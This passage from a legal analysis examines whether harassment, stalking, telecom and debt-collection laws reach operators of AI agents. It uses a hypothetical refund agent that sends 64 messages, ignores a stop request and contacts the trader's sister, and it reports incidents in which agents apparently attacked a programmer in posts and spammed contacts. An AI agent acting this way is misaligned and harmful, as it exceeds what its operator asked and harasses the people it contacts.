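Many of these offences depend on a course of conduct, and some American definitions refer to its purpose. For the federal stalking offence, the U.S. Code's *§ 2266. Definitions* describes a pattern "composed of 2 or more acts, evidencing a continuity of purpose". North Dakota uses nearly the same words. New York's statute does not define a course of conduct, but the state's judges have used the phrase, according to its model jury instructions, the New York State Unified Court System's *Stalking in the Fourth Degree*.

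The phrase describes how the acts relate to each other, and their shared purpose does not have to be a bad one. An AI agent meets the requirement almost automatically, because all of its messages serve the goal its operator gave it. In the refund example, that goal links the 64 messages into one pattern but does not show that the operator wanted to harass anyone. Under the federal statute, a prosecutor would therefore still have to prove intent separately.

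The phrase fits the MJ Rathbun incident less easily. The two posts and the comment about Scott Shambaugh shared the purpose of attacking him for rejecting the code, but according to the operator, no human had that purpose. A prosecutor would have to argue that the agent's own aim could provide the continuity.

None of these definitions sets a minimum length of time. This matters because an AI agent can do in an afternoon what might take a human stalker months. In February 2026 a federal jury in California convicted Cynthia Raygoza of stalking over a confrontation that her lawyer said lasted about 90 minutes. She and two others had followed an immigration agent's car to his street and streamed the events online. The judge had told the jury that it could treat each communication with the immigration agent or his family as a separate act in a course of conduct.

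In *Notice of Motion and Motion by Defendant Cynthia Raygoza* (2026), her lawyer, Gregory Nicolaysen, asked the judge to overturn the verdict. He argued that Congress meant to punish persistent pursuit, that earlier stalking prosecutions in the district had covered days or months of conduct, and that a 1998 study found stalking lasts 1.8 years on average. This is one side's argument, but it identifies a real weakness in a definition that only counts acts. The objection applies less to the refund example, where the messages continued over five days and across several channels. If the agent had sent all 64 in 90 minutes, the operator could make the same argument.

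In New York and North Dakota, the course of conduct must also be "directed at a specific person". Under New York's model instructions, defendants must have the conscious objective of engaging in conduct directed at that person. This is easy to prove against the refund operator, who chose the trader. If Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, they released an agent into a community of programmers and the agent picked its own target. That operator would have a strong defence in New York, even though the agent's posts were plainly about one man.

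Posts about a person also differ from messages to that person. In *Burkert*, the appeal court that first overturned the conviction reasoned that the flyers were directed at other officers, who might be willing readers, and not at the colleague in the photograph. The refund agent sends its emails and texts directly to the trader, but its public comments may be directed mainly at the trader's customers, so a defence lawyer would try to exclude those comments from the count.

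### Whether a refund claim justifies 64 messages

Where a statute requires that the conduct serve "no legitimate purpose", the operator will say that every message served one, namely recovering a debt.

Rosenblatt's definition in *Stuart* favours the operator. A person has no legitimate purpose if they lack any "reason or justification to engage someone" except to hound, frighten, intimidate or threaten them. A refund claim is plainly a reason to engage a trader. New York's model jury instructions cite *Stuart* but refer instead to a reason "to engage in a course of conduct" directed at the person. That wording suggests the jury should consider the 64 messages together, and a refund claim may not be a reason to write to the trader about thirteen times a day.

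New Jersey's courts have tended to excuse unpleasant conduct that arises from a genuine dispute. The New Jersey Law Revision Commission's *Final Report Regarding Harassment N.J.S. 2C:33-4* (2020) describes a man who sent his brother many coarse text messages during an argument over their parents' care. The court found the messages had a legitimate purpose and concluded that he had not intended to harass. In another case, a man who photographed a woman's house late at night would not be guilty if he was collecting evidence for a custody dispute.

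The commission criticized the reasoning about the brothers because the man could have had a legitimate purpose and also intended to harass. It thought the same might have been true in an earlier case about debt collection. It proposed punishing a person who intends to harm or seriously alarm someone and acts either without legitimate justification or "in a manner clearly excessive in light of any legitimate justification". In the refund example, a court could then accept the debt as genuine and still find 64 messages excessive. But the proposal would also require proof of intent to harm or alarm, which is missing in version A and doubtful in version B. New Jersey has not adopted the proposal. The statute's text on WomensLaw's page *2C:33-4. Harassment*, updated in December 2025, still requires a "purpose to harass".

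The refund claim probably justifies the first few messages. It may also justify some contact after the stop request, such as a final demand or a warning of legal action, because a stop request does not cancel a debt. By the fortieth reminder, though, the trader knows everything about the claim that a message could tell them, and further messages can only add pressure. Contacting the sister is even harder to justify, because she owes nothing. The UK Supreme Court's reasoning in *Hayes v Willoughby*, that a purpose stops protecting someone once their persistence becomes irrational, supports this conclusion.

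The outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. New York's prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had no legitimate purpose, and a genuine debt gives a jury an obvious reason to doubt that. In England, under section 1(3) of the 1997 Act, the defendant must show that pursuing the course of conduct was reasonable in the particular circumstances. In Singapore, too, the defendant must prove the defence of reasonable conduct. An operator who watched an agent ignore a stop request for three days would struggle to prove that the conduct was reasonable. In Colorado the refund claim is not a defence in itself, although it may affect whether a reasonable person would be seriously distressed.

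### Likely results under each statute

The operator in version A would probably not be convicted under any of these statutes, though there is some doubt in Colorado. Lowering the required state of mind from purpose to negligence makes little difference to that operator, because even the English test starts from what the defendant knew. It makes a large difference in version B, where the request to stop gives the operator that knowledge and the remaining obstacles to conviction vary by country.

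| Statute | Mental element | Number of acts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal stalking, 18 U.S.C. 2261A(2) | Intent to harass, intimidate, injure or kill | Two or more | A: not guilty. B: not guilty unless the operator wanted the messages to cause distress |
| Model Penal Code 250.4 | Purpose to harass | One for some conduct, such as a telephone call; repeated messages or a course of conduct for others | A: not guilty. B: probably not guilty |
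| New York Penal Law 120.45 | Intent to pursue the course of conduct; knows or should know its effect | A course of conduct, with no fixed number | A: probably not guilty. B: uncertain, because the refund may be a legitimate purpose |
| Colorado 18-3-602(1)(c) | Knowledge of the contact; none about distress | More than one occasion | A: probably not guilty, but arguable. B: probably guilty |
| North Dakota stalking | Intent to pursue the course of conduct | Two or more | A: probably not guilty. B: uncertain, because the refund may be a legitimate purpose |
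| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Intentional conduct | Repeated or continuous for stalking and threats | A and B: outside the offences that states must create |
| Canada, section 264 before the 2026 change | Knowledge or recklessness about harassment | Repeated communication | A: not guilty. B: probably not guilty, because the trader does not fear for anyone's safety |
| Australia, section 474.17 | Intent to use the service; recklessness about its harassing quality | One | A: not guilty. B: may well be guilty |
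| England and Wales, 1997 Act | Knows or ought to know that it is harassment | At least two occasions | A: probably not guilty. B: probably guilty |
| Singapore, 2014 Act | Intends distress, or knows or ought to know that it is likely | A course of conduct | A: probably not guilty. B: probably guilty |

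## Laws written for machines and automated messages

Legislators wrote most harassment and stalking statutes with a human sender in mind, but some laws expressly cover machines. North Dakota added robots to its harassment and stalking offences in 2025. Telephone law has covered automatic diallers for much longer, and parts of it impose liability without proof that anyone meant to harass.

### North Dakota's robot law

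North Dakota's House Bill 1429 began in January 2025 as a bill about drones flying over farms. According to the Legislative Assembly's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), its sponsor, Representative Dawson Holle, asked members to imagine a drone crashing into a dairy pen and slicing open a cow. Opponents from the drone industry replied that only the federal government may regulate airspace. The House then broadened the bill from drones to robots and passed a version that banned most surveillance by robot.

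The House version also made it a crime to harass livestock with a robot "intentionally or recklessly". On 27 March a Senate committee deleted the whole text and instead added robots to the state's existing harassment and stalking sections. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Proposed Amendments to First Engrossment Engrossed House Bill No. 1429* (2025) sets out both texts. The harassment offence in the final version protects people and requires intent, so recklessness is not enough.

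Open States' *HB 1429* (2025) records unanimous votes in both chambers. The changes took effect on 1 August 2025, according to ungovr's *North Dakota*, which tracks AI legislation.

Both amended sections define a robot as "an artificial object or system that senses, processes, and acts using technology", and the definition expressly includes AI. "System" is a broad word, and an agent that reads an inbox, works out a reply and sends it arguably does all three. A defence lawyer could still point to the bill's origins and argue that it concerns physical machines with sensors.

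The harassment section now covers using a robot for "offensive conduct with no legitimate purpose", provided the person intends to frighten or harass someone. This adds little for messages, because an older item in the same section already covered repeated electronic communication with no purpose of legitimate communication, and it requires the same intent. The new item is more useful against someone who hovers a drone outside a neighbour's window. It does not make the refund operator easier to convict, because the operator's aim is to get $180.

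The stalking section could matter more, because lack of intent to frighten is no defence under it. Under the amendment, a course of conduct includes anything a person does through a robot that is "in the direct control of the person". Whether the section covers an AI agent could depend on what that phrase means.

On a narrow reading, the phrase "direct control" excludes a robot that chooses its own steps. The legislature could have left the phrase out, as it did in the harassment offence and in the part of the stalking section that covers tracking someone's location with a robot. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), a law on police robots from the same session, supports this reading. It defines "autonomously" as operating "without direct human control" and "remotely" as "directly controlled by human action and decisions". If the stalking section uses the words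 in the same way, a person steering a drone has direct control, but an operator who gives an agent a goal and goes away does not. The police definitions apply only to their own chapter, so they show how legislators used the words that year but do not bind a judge in a stalking case.

On a wide reading, "includes" only introduces an example. The definition already covers any pattern of two or more acts with a continuity of purpose, and people have always been able to stalk using tools. The sentence about robots would then confirm the obvious case and leave other cases undecided.

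The bill's history gives the wide reading some support. The Senate committee met for only ten minutes on the amendment, and the minutes give no reason for the phrase. The drafting also has at least one mistake. The harassment section still reserves its heavier penalty for offences under "subdivision a of subsection 1", although subsection 1 now contains only the definition of a robot. Because nobody seems to have checked the text closely, a judge might hesitate to treat an exclusion in it as deliberate.

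The narrow reading still seems more likely to prevail, because the words about control would otherwise have no effect and because courts usually resolve doubts in the defendant's favour. It would give the operator in version A of the refund example a further defence. The company in version C could use the same defence, since it steers none of the agents it runs for its 10,000 customers. Version B is harder because the operator can see the messages and halt them at any moment, which is a kind of control, but does not choose what the agent does next.

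The narrow reading also gives operators a reason not to supervise their agents. An operator who approves every message has direct control and could be guilty of stalking, while one who tells the agent "you respond, dont ask me", as MJ Rathbun's did, might not be. In California civil cases, by contrast, defendants cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence. The wording of North Dakota's law is unlikely to change before 2027, when the legislature holds its next regular session.

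### Federal law on repeated calls

Section 223 of Title 47 is the main federal statute on harassing telephone calls. According to govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 223*, it punishes anyone who "makes or causes" another person's telephone to ring repeatedly or continuously, with intent to harass someone at that number. The word "causes" would cover automatic redialling like Hardy's.

A separate item covers repeated calls, or repeated contact through a telecommunications device, if the two sides communicate and the caller acts "solely to harass" a specific person. An operator with a genuine refund claim has another reason to call, so a charge under this item would fail unless the claim were a pretext. A third item covers anonymous contact, but it also requires intent to abuse, threaten or harass. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

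The statute also applies to a person who "knowingly permits" others to use a telecommunications facility under their control for any of these activities, but only if the person intends that the facility "be used for such activity", meaning harassment. The operator in version B seems to fit the first part, since they control the accounts, see the messages and let them continue, but letting an agent continue in the hope of a refund does not meet the intent requirement.

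Without this second condition, a telephone company could be committing a federal crime if it knew a customer was making nuisance calls and did not disconnect the line. A company that hosts AI agents would be in the same position as soon as it received a credible complaint. Congress avoided that result, but the same condition also protects careless operators and those who watch a stream of messages and do nothing.

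### Consent and damages for each call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (official text on govinfo) makes it unlawful to call certain numbers, including mobile phones, with an automatic dialling system or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given prior express consent or there is an emergency. The recipient can sue for $500 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater, and the court can triple the award if the caller acted wilfully or knowingly. The Act does not require proof that the caller meant to annoy or distress anyone.

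In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which it administers. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, trial judges have not had to follow the FCC's interpretation. They may well agree with it, because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

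Suppose the refund agent had called the trader's mobile ten times with a synthetic voice after the trader asked it to stop. If the law treats those calls as the operator's, the trader could claim $5,000, or up to $15,000 if the operator knew about them. The operator in version A, who knew nothing, would still owe $5,000. If all 64 contacts in the $180 dispute had been calls of this kind and the trader had never consented to any, the lower figure would be $32,000.

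But the agent in the refund example did not make voice calls, and the Act's rules on automated calls do not cover emails or public comments. The FCC treats texts as calls, but a text has no voice, so the trader would have to show that the agent used an "automatic telephone dialing system". In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that texts one trader because its operator named that trader does not work this way. Congress wrote the Act in response to machines that dialled thousands of strangers, so it is poorly suited to software that repeatedly contacts one person.

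A trader who gives customers a mobile number has probably consented to some calls about their work, but the stop request on day two would withdraw that consent. Until recently, callers had to honour a request made by any reasonable method. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* that new FCC rules, due to take effect on 25 November 2026, let callers choose a single method instead. This can be a key press or voice prompt, a text reply with a set word such as "stop", or a particular website or telephone number. The caller must disclose the chosen method clearly in the call or text, and can then ignore requests made in other ways.

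An operator could therefore program an agent to announce that only the word "stop", sent by text, will end the messages. If the trader instead emailed "please leave me alone", consent under the Act would continue. Under a harassment statute, the email would still be good evidence that the operator knew the contact was unwelcome, if the operator saw it. The refund operator did not specify an opt-out method, so the old rule applies and any reasonable request to stop is enough to withdraw consent.

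The new rules also let callers treat an opt-out from an informational message as covering only that category of message. For example, a company could stop sending payment reminders but continue sending account notices. But an opt-out from a message that contains advertising ends consent to all of that caller's marketing.

### Inferring intent from a call log

US debt-collection law requires intent but allows the number of calls to prove it. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, at 15 U.S.C. 1692d(5), forbids collectors from calling someone repeatedly or continuously "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". For decades, judges had to decide in each case how many calls showed that intent, until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, set a number in Regulation F.

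The CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* presumes a violation if a debt collector calls a person about a particular debt more than seven times within seven consecutive days, or calls again within seven days of speaking to the person about the debt, counting the day of the conversation as the first. It presumes that a collector who stays within both limits has complied.

The following invented log shows how this works. A collection company's AI agent is calling a consumer about one credit card debt.

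| Day | Calls that day | Calls in the seven days ending that day | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2, unanswered | 2 | Compliance |
| Tuesday | 1, unanswered | 3 | Compliance |
| Wednesday | 2, unanswered | 5 | Compliance |
| Thursday | 1, unanswered | 6 | Compliance |
| Friday | 1, unanswered | 7 | Compliance |
| Second Monday | 1, answered, with a conversation about the debt | 6 | Compliance |
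| Second Thursday | 1, unanswered | 3 | Violation, because of Monday's conversation |

One more call on the first Saturday or Sunday would have been the eighth within seven days, and the regulation would have presumed a violation. By waiting until Monday, the agent let the first two calls drop out of the count. The call on the second Thursday is only the third in seven days, but it breaks the other limit because the agent should have waited until the following Monday after Monday's conversation.

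Other evidence can rebut either presumption. The collector's case would be stronger if the Thursday call supplied information about the debt that the consumer had asked for on Monday. Calls that the law requires, or that relate directly to a pending lawsuit over the debt, also count in the collector's favour.

A collector can stay within the call limits and still be liable. The CFPB gives the example of a collector that makes one call on a Wednesday and six more that Friday. The seven calls are within the limits, but making six of them in one day may show intent to harass. Calling after the person has asked the collector to stop may also show it.

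The CFPB's commentary adds that, when anyone tries to rebut either presumption, collectors "intend the natural consequence of their actions". This makes the rule unusually well suited to AI agents. A company that never looked at its agent's call log would have little success arguing that nobody there wanted to annoy the consumer. The statute still refers to intent, but the company would have to justify the calls.

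The count has gaps. It applies to each debt separately, so a person with three debts could receive 21 calls in a week without triggering the presumption of a violation. If a collector learns that a number belongs to someone else, its earlier calls to that number do not count towards the consumer's total. The count also excludes texts and emails.

Regulation F covers texts and emails under a general ban on conduct "the natural consequence of which is to harass, oppress, or abuse any person". The ban does not require intent, and it applies to every medium, including social media. In one of the CFPB's examples, a collector likely violates the ban by sending numerous unsolicited texts a day for several days to a consumer who never replies. In another, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in a week, which the regulation's call limit allows, and also sends several emails. The CFPB says the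 combined effect is likely to be harassment even if neither the calls nor the emails would be unlawful alone.

These rules were still in force on 16 July 2026, when they appeared in eCFR's *Part 1006—Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020), part of the online version of the federal code. The CFPB has been cutting back its rules under the Trump administration, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) lists only one planned change specific to debt collection. It would change the test for a "larger participant" in the market, which determines which companies the CFPB supervises, and would not affect the call limits.

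### Ofcom and silent calls

British telephone regulation offers a closer precedent for harm that a machine causes and nobody wants. A call centre's dialler rings more numbers than its staff can handle, because many people will not pick up. When too many do, some of them hear nothing. Answering-machine detection software can also cause silent calls by mistaking a person for a machine and hanging up. The company gains nothing from a silent call, but a person who receives several may find them threatening.

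Sections 128 to 130 of the Communications Act 2003 let Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, penalise "persistent misuse" of a network or service. Under *Persistent Misuse* (2016), Ofcom's policy since March 2017, misuse includes using a network in a way that causes or is likely to cause "unnecessary annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety". Misuse is persistent if it happens often enough to show either a pattern of behaviour or recklessness about whether people suffer those effects. Ofcom can therefore show persistence from the pattern alone, without proving that anyone at the company responsible noticed the risk.

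Ofcom treats silent calls as misuse whenever they result from something within the caller's "responsibility or control", which includes its calling technology. This is much broader than North Dakota's "direct control", because a company is responsible for its dialler even when nobody is directing it. In *Ferguson v British Gas*, the Court of Appeal similarly rejected a company's attempt to blame its computer for threatening letters. Ofcom can also act against an organisation that hires others, such as an outside call centre, to make its calls.

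The policy makes some allowance for accidents. Ofcom usually examines a period of six to twelve weeks, and it is more likely to find persistent misuse if the problem is too frequent to result from human error, one employee's misbehaviour or an isolated technical fault.

Ofcom, for example, fined Debt Masters Direct, the trading name of XS Remarketing Ltd, £150,000 after investigating its calls between 9 March and 28 April 2014 (Ofcom, 2023). The company had made multiple abandoned and silent calls in each of 37 24-hour periods. During seven of those periods it was trying to fix an error, but it did not suspend its dialler or adjust the settings to reduce the risk of more such calls.

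Other fines under the policy that Ofcom revised in 2010 ranged from £8,000 to £750,000. According to ITPro's *TalkTalk hit with £750k Ofcom silent calls fine*, Ofcom imposed the largest on the telecoms company TalkTalk for about 9,000 silent calls in seven weeks of 2011, which works out to roughly £83 a call.

Ofcom closed its silent-call programme in January 2023, after annual complaints had fallen from 42,822 in 2016 to 15,186. However, its *Refresher messaging on Silent and Abandoned Calls* (2026) reminded companies in January 2026 that they could still face penalties of up to £2 million.

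### Which technique would catch the refund example

The refund agent's 64 messages were emails, texts and public comments, so a limit on telephone calls would not have stopped any of them. Such a limit could even push an agent towards other channels. An agent that has used its seven calls and still has no answer may turn to email, where Regulation F does not limit the number of messages. A limit on total contacts across all channels would be harder to evade, and a company could easily build one into its software. But operators might treat the limit as an allowance and program every agent to use all of it.

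Consent rules are also limited by their definitions. They would be powerful if they covered any unwanted message from an AI agent, because the operator's ignorance would not matter. But coverage under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act depends on whether the agent used a synthetic voice or a particular kind of dialler. Neither that Act nor Regulation F would cover MJ Rathbun's posts.

The wording of Regulation F's general ban fits the refund example best. Sixty-four messages in five days closely resemble the CFPB's example of numerous texts a day, and the refund agent also ignored a stop request and contacted the trader's sister. If the ban applied to everyone, the messages would probably breach it in all three versions, because it depends on the natural consequence of the conduct. But it applies only to debt collectors, who are mostly businesses collecting consumer debts for others. The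 operator in versions A and B is collecting their own money, and in every version the trader owes the money as a business.

One reason to confine such a broad ban to professionals is that a person who lends money to a friend and sends too many reminders would otherwise break the law without realising that the reminders had become oppressive. Collectors contact debtors for a living and can fairly be expected to keep track of how often they do so. A company that runs agents for 10,000 customers is in much the same position, even when the debts are not consumer debts.

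In the UK, Ofcom could use its power against that company. Texts and emails travel over communications networks as calls do, although most of Ofcom's published examples concern calls. The complaints in the company's log would help to show a pattern, and leaving the agents running would resemble Debt Masters Direct's failure to suspend its dialler. Ofcom could act even if few recipients had received enough messages to bring their own harassment claims, because its cases combine calls to many people, whereas harassment law generally requires repeated conduct towards a particular person.

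The customer who wanted the $180 might also be liable in theory, for engaging the company to send messages on their behalf. But Ofcom prioritizes the cases that cause the most consumer harm, so it would be unlikely to investigate one customer, or the individual operators in versions A and B, over five days of messages to one trader.

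## Prosecutions in which software made the contact

Courts have convicted several people over messages or calls sent or made by a program. The prosecution usually had little trouble proving intent, because the defendant had set up the program to do roughly what it did. Intent was harder to prove when the defendant denied foreseeing the result or had a purpose other than upsetting people, as most operators of AI agents would.

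### The Florence chatbots

In *United States v. Florence*, the defendant used AI chatbots as part of a stalking campaign. From 2008 to 2024, James Florence Jr., an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, tormented women he knew. He broke into their accounts, impersonated them, published doctored photographs with their personal details and urged strangers to contact them. He used more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025).

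In April 2025 Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking under section 2261A(2), the federal offence that requires intent to harass, intimidate, injure or kill. He also admitted one count of possessing child sexual abuse images. On 23 July Judge Richard Stearns sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release.

According to the *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2025), the defendant used one victim's name and image to create at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024, and gave them her personal and professional details. If a stranger asked one of the chatbots where she lived, it could give her real home address and add "Why don't you come over?"

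The chatbots composed these replies themselves from the details Florence had supplied and the strangers' questions, and he did not need to be online. Someone who puts a woman's address into a chatbot that impersonates her, and opens it to strangers, plainly intends them to get the address, so a defence that the software chose to reveal it would have been weak. The innocent-agent doctrine, which covers people who commit offences through someone or something without a guilty mind, supports the same conclusion.

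Plenty of evidence besides the chatbots also pointed to his purpose. He posted the same woman's details with captions urging people to humiliate her. He hid his identity with virtual private networks and foreign email providers that ignore requests from US police. Federal agents searched his devices and found photographs from the impersonation accounts and a file of passwords associated with her.

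The case is a limited precedent for AI agents. Because Florence pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide whether a chatbot's words were his conduct. The chatbots talked to strangers, not to the victim. She received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from people she did not know, but the agreed facts do not connect any of them to a chatbot. Florence had also used at least 30 accounts against her, so the charge would probably have succeeded without the chatbots. His sentence does not indicate what a court would impose for harassment by chatbot, because it also covers the images count, which alone carried up to 20 years in prison, according to *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025).

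### Programs that did more than the defendant admitted wanting

Some older cases involve much simpler programs, but the defendants made arguments that an agent's operator might also make.

David Lennon was 16 when the British insurer Domestic & General dismissed him after three months. On 30 January 2004 he started a mail-bombing program, Avalanche, set to "mail until stopped". It sent the company about half a million emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. The program copied each email to other employees, and the company's servers received an estimated five million emails in total.

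Prosecutors charged Lennon with computer misuse, not harassment. They had to prove that he caused an unauthorised change to a computer's contents, knew it was unauthorised and intended to impair the computer's operation or access to its data. His lawyer argued that anyone with an email server consents to receiving email, so each message was authorised, and that nobody could say at which message the consent ended. A district judge dismissed the charge.

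The prosecution won its appeal to the High Court of Justice in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). Mr Justice Jack compared the company to a householder who allows visitors to walk up to the front door but does not agree to have the letter box choked with rubbish. He held that the court should consider the emails as a whole, because Lennon had his purpose from the beginning and set off all the emails with a single act, starting the program. Jack suggested deciding whether Lennon knew the emails were unauthorised by asking what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked the company for permission to start Avalanche.

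Lennon told police that he had wanted only a "bit of a mess up" and had not realised the repercussions. Other evidence made this hard to believe. In the last few hours the emails came from different addresses to get past attempts to block them, and the final message read "it won't stop". He also said he had rejected another kind of attack because it would have slowed the network for only a few hours. He later pleaded guilty and received a two-month curfew with an electronic tag, according to Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew*.

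Jack's reasoning would apply to anyone who starts an AI agent in order to wear a person down, even if they never watch it afterwards. But it helps the operator in version A of the refund example, whose purpose at the start was to recover $180. The trader would probably have agreed to receive a message about a refund if the operator had asked. The trader would have refused to receive 64 messages, but the operator never planned to send that many.

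Allan Carlson, a baseball fan in California who was unhappy with how the Philadelphia Phillies were run, sent mass emails about it under other people's names. Undeliverable copies bounced back to the people whose addresses he had used, and one sports writer received 6,638 of them. Carlson admitted sending the emails but denied knowing that they would flood those inboxes, whereas Lennon wanted his emails to arrive.

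A jury convicted Carlson of intentionally damaging computers, and he received four years in prison for this and identity fraud. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the verdict in *United States v. Carlson* (2006). Carlson knew how to harvest addresses, route mail through other computers and fake a sender. The court held that a jury could infer from this expertise and his actions that he intended the consequences.

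A prosecutor could use *Carlson* against an operator who says that an agent went further than expected. A software engineer who has run agents for months will find it harder to claim surprise than someone who has just installed one. However, an email expert would know that undeliverable mail normally goes back to the address in the sender field, whereas an expert in AI agents knows only that an agent might start pestering someone. Awareness of that risk is closer to recklessness than to intent.

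In October 2016 Meetkumar Desai, an Arizona teenager, posted a link to a web page whose code made phones call 911, which received more than 300 hang-up calls in three days. According to KJZZ's *Arizona Teen Sentenced After Computer Tampering With 911 System* (2017), he too said he had made a mistake, by releasing code he had written as a joke. He pleaded guilty to computer tampering and received three years' probation. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Teen Sentenced After 911 Call System Computer Tampering* called the attack "reckless".

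Because of the plea, no court decided at trial whether the release was accidental. Even if it was, Desai had written code to make the calls, whereas the refund operator never asked for a stream of messages.

### Callers who wanted something other than distress

A program's settings may prove that someone wanted it to make calls, but not that they wanted to upset anyone. The leading case on this distinction involved human callers, but it interprets section 223, the federal statute on harassing telephone calls, which can also apply to automatic redialling.

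On election day in 2002, a telemarketing firm working for Republican officials in New Hampshire made hundreds of hang-up calls to the state Democratic Party and a firefighters' union, which were offering voters lifts to the polls. The Department of Justice's *Telemarketing Firm Official Pleads Guilty in New Hampshire Phone Jamming Case* (2006) states that the firm's employees placed the calls. The calls blocked six lines for about 85 minutes. James Tobin, a regional party official, had referred the planner to someone who could arrange them. A jury convicted him of helping to make telephones ring repeatedly "with intent to harass".

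The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit overturned the conviction in *United States v. Tobin* (2007). The court held that harassing someone means provoking an adverse reaction in them, so an intent to block their telephone is not enough. It left open whether it was enough for Tobin to know that the calls would upset people.

The trial judge, Steven McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, then acquitted Tobin in *United States v. Tobin* (2008). He held that causing upset must be one of the caller's aims, though not necessarily the only one. If knowing that a call would cause upset were enough, he reasoned, the statute would cover legitimate sales, fundraising and debt-collection calls. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit agreed in *United States v. Tobin* (2009), where the government conceded that harassment had not been Tobin's purpose.

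If the refund agent had made telephone calls, this ruling would protect the operator in version A. It might also protect the operator in version B, unless that operator was relying on distress to make the trader pay.

The ruling binds federal courts only in four New England states and Puerto Rico, and it concerns only repeated ringing. The judges thought that knowledge was probably enough for the separate offence of anonymous calls, because hiding one's identity is already suspicious. An operator in version B whose agent concealed whom it was calling for would therefore be at greater legal risk.

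Steve Kramer's case involved AI, although the software only read out a script. Kramer, a political consultant, arranged 9,581 calls to New Hampshire voters on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. The voters heard an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice telling them to "save your vote for the November election".

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how carefully Kramer planned the calls. He wrote the script and included "malarkey" because Biden was known for using the word. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording and gave a calling company a list of voters and a start time. He chose the number that recipients would see, which belonged to the family of a prominent local Democrat, and later called that choice "a deliberate move by me". Once the calls were in the news, he texted the magician "shhhhhhh".

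The FCC concluded from this evidence that Kramer had falsified the caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. It fined him $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was serious. The FCC also found that he meant to harm the local Democrat, who had to deal with calls from confused voters. Kramer never answered the allegations, so nobody tested these findings at a hearing. He also lost a civil case by default, according to the League of Women Voters.

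In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of all the state criminal charges against him, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer admitted organising the calls but testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) that the defence argued the voter suppression law did not apply, because the national party had not sanctioned the primary. The defence also argued that the recording never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate.

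Juries do not give reasons, but these arguments were mostly about the scope of election law, so the acquittal is poor evidence that using AI makes intent harder to prove. Kramer, like Tobin, had clearly planned the calls, and the prosecution's difficulty was fitting them to the offence.

### The search for a charge over undirected contact

A general web search in English in early December 2026 found no harassment or stalking charge in any country against an operator who had not directed the contact. Such a charge may still exist, because the search did not cover court records, news databases or sources in other languages, and a minor case in a local court might never be reported.

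A recent stalking prosecution involved AI as an adviser to the defendant. Brett Dadig, from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to cyberstalking, interstate stalking and making threats, according to the AI Incident Database. ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged him, but he pursued the women himself. FindLaw notes that prosecutors did not accuse ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, of any wrongdoing.

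In what may be the real event closest to version A, the operator was among the victims. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had been using an OpenClaw agent to compile a daily news digest. In early 2026 he gave it access to his iMessage account. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.

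The search found no charge over this incident, and a prosecutor would probably struggle to prove intent. Boyd had given the software access to an account, and he was receiving the unwanted messages himself. If the agent had sent all 500 messages to a stranger, the stranger might have been frightened, but there would be no more evidence that Boyd wanted this.

### Configuration and logs as evidence of intent

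Much the same kinds of evidence recur in these cases, and version A has almost none of it.

| Evidence | Examples | Version A |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Kramer's script, list of voters and start time | The operator planned to recover $180 |
| Configuration | The home address in Florence's chatbots; Lennon's "mail until stopped" setting | The operator supplied a goal and three accounts, with no instruction to keep going after a refusal |
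| Concealment | Florence's foreign email providers; the false senders used by Lennon, Carlson and Kramer | No sign of any, and a refund demand normally has to identify who wants the money |
| Continuing after objections | Lennon's changes of address to defeat blocking | The stop request reached only the agent |

The operator in version A chose the target and left the agent unattended for five days, which may suggest carelessness but is not evidence of a wish to harass.

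An agent's configuration can be stronger evidence of intent than Avalanche's could be, because people often give agents instructions in ordinary language. "Ask for my $180 back" is consistent with an innocent purpose, while "make her life miserable until she pays" is close to an admission of intent to harass. A prosecutor could also use changes to the settings. Failing to set a limit on messages may be an oversight, but an operator who removes a limit that came with the software has presumably thought about what will happen next.

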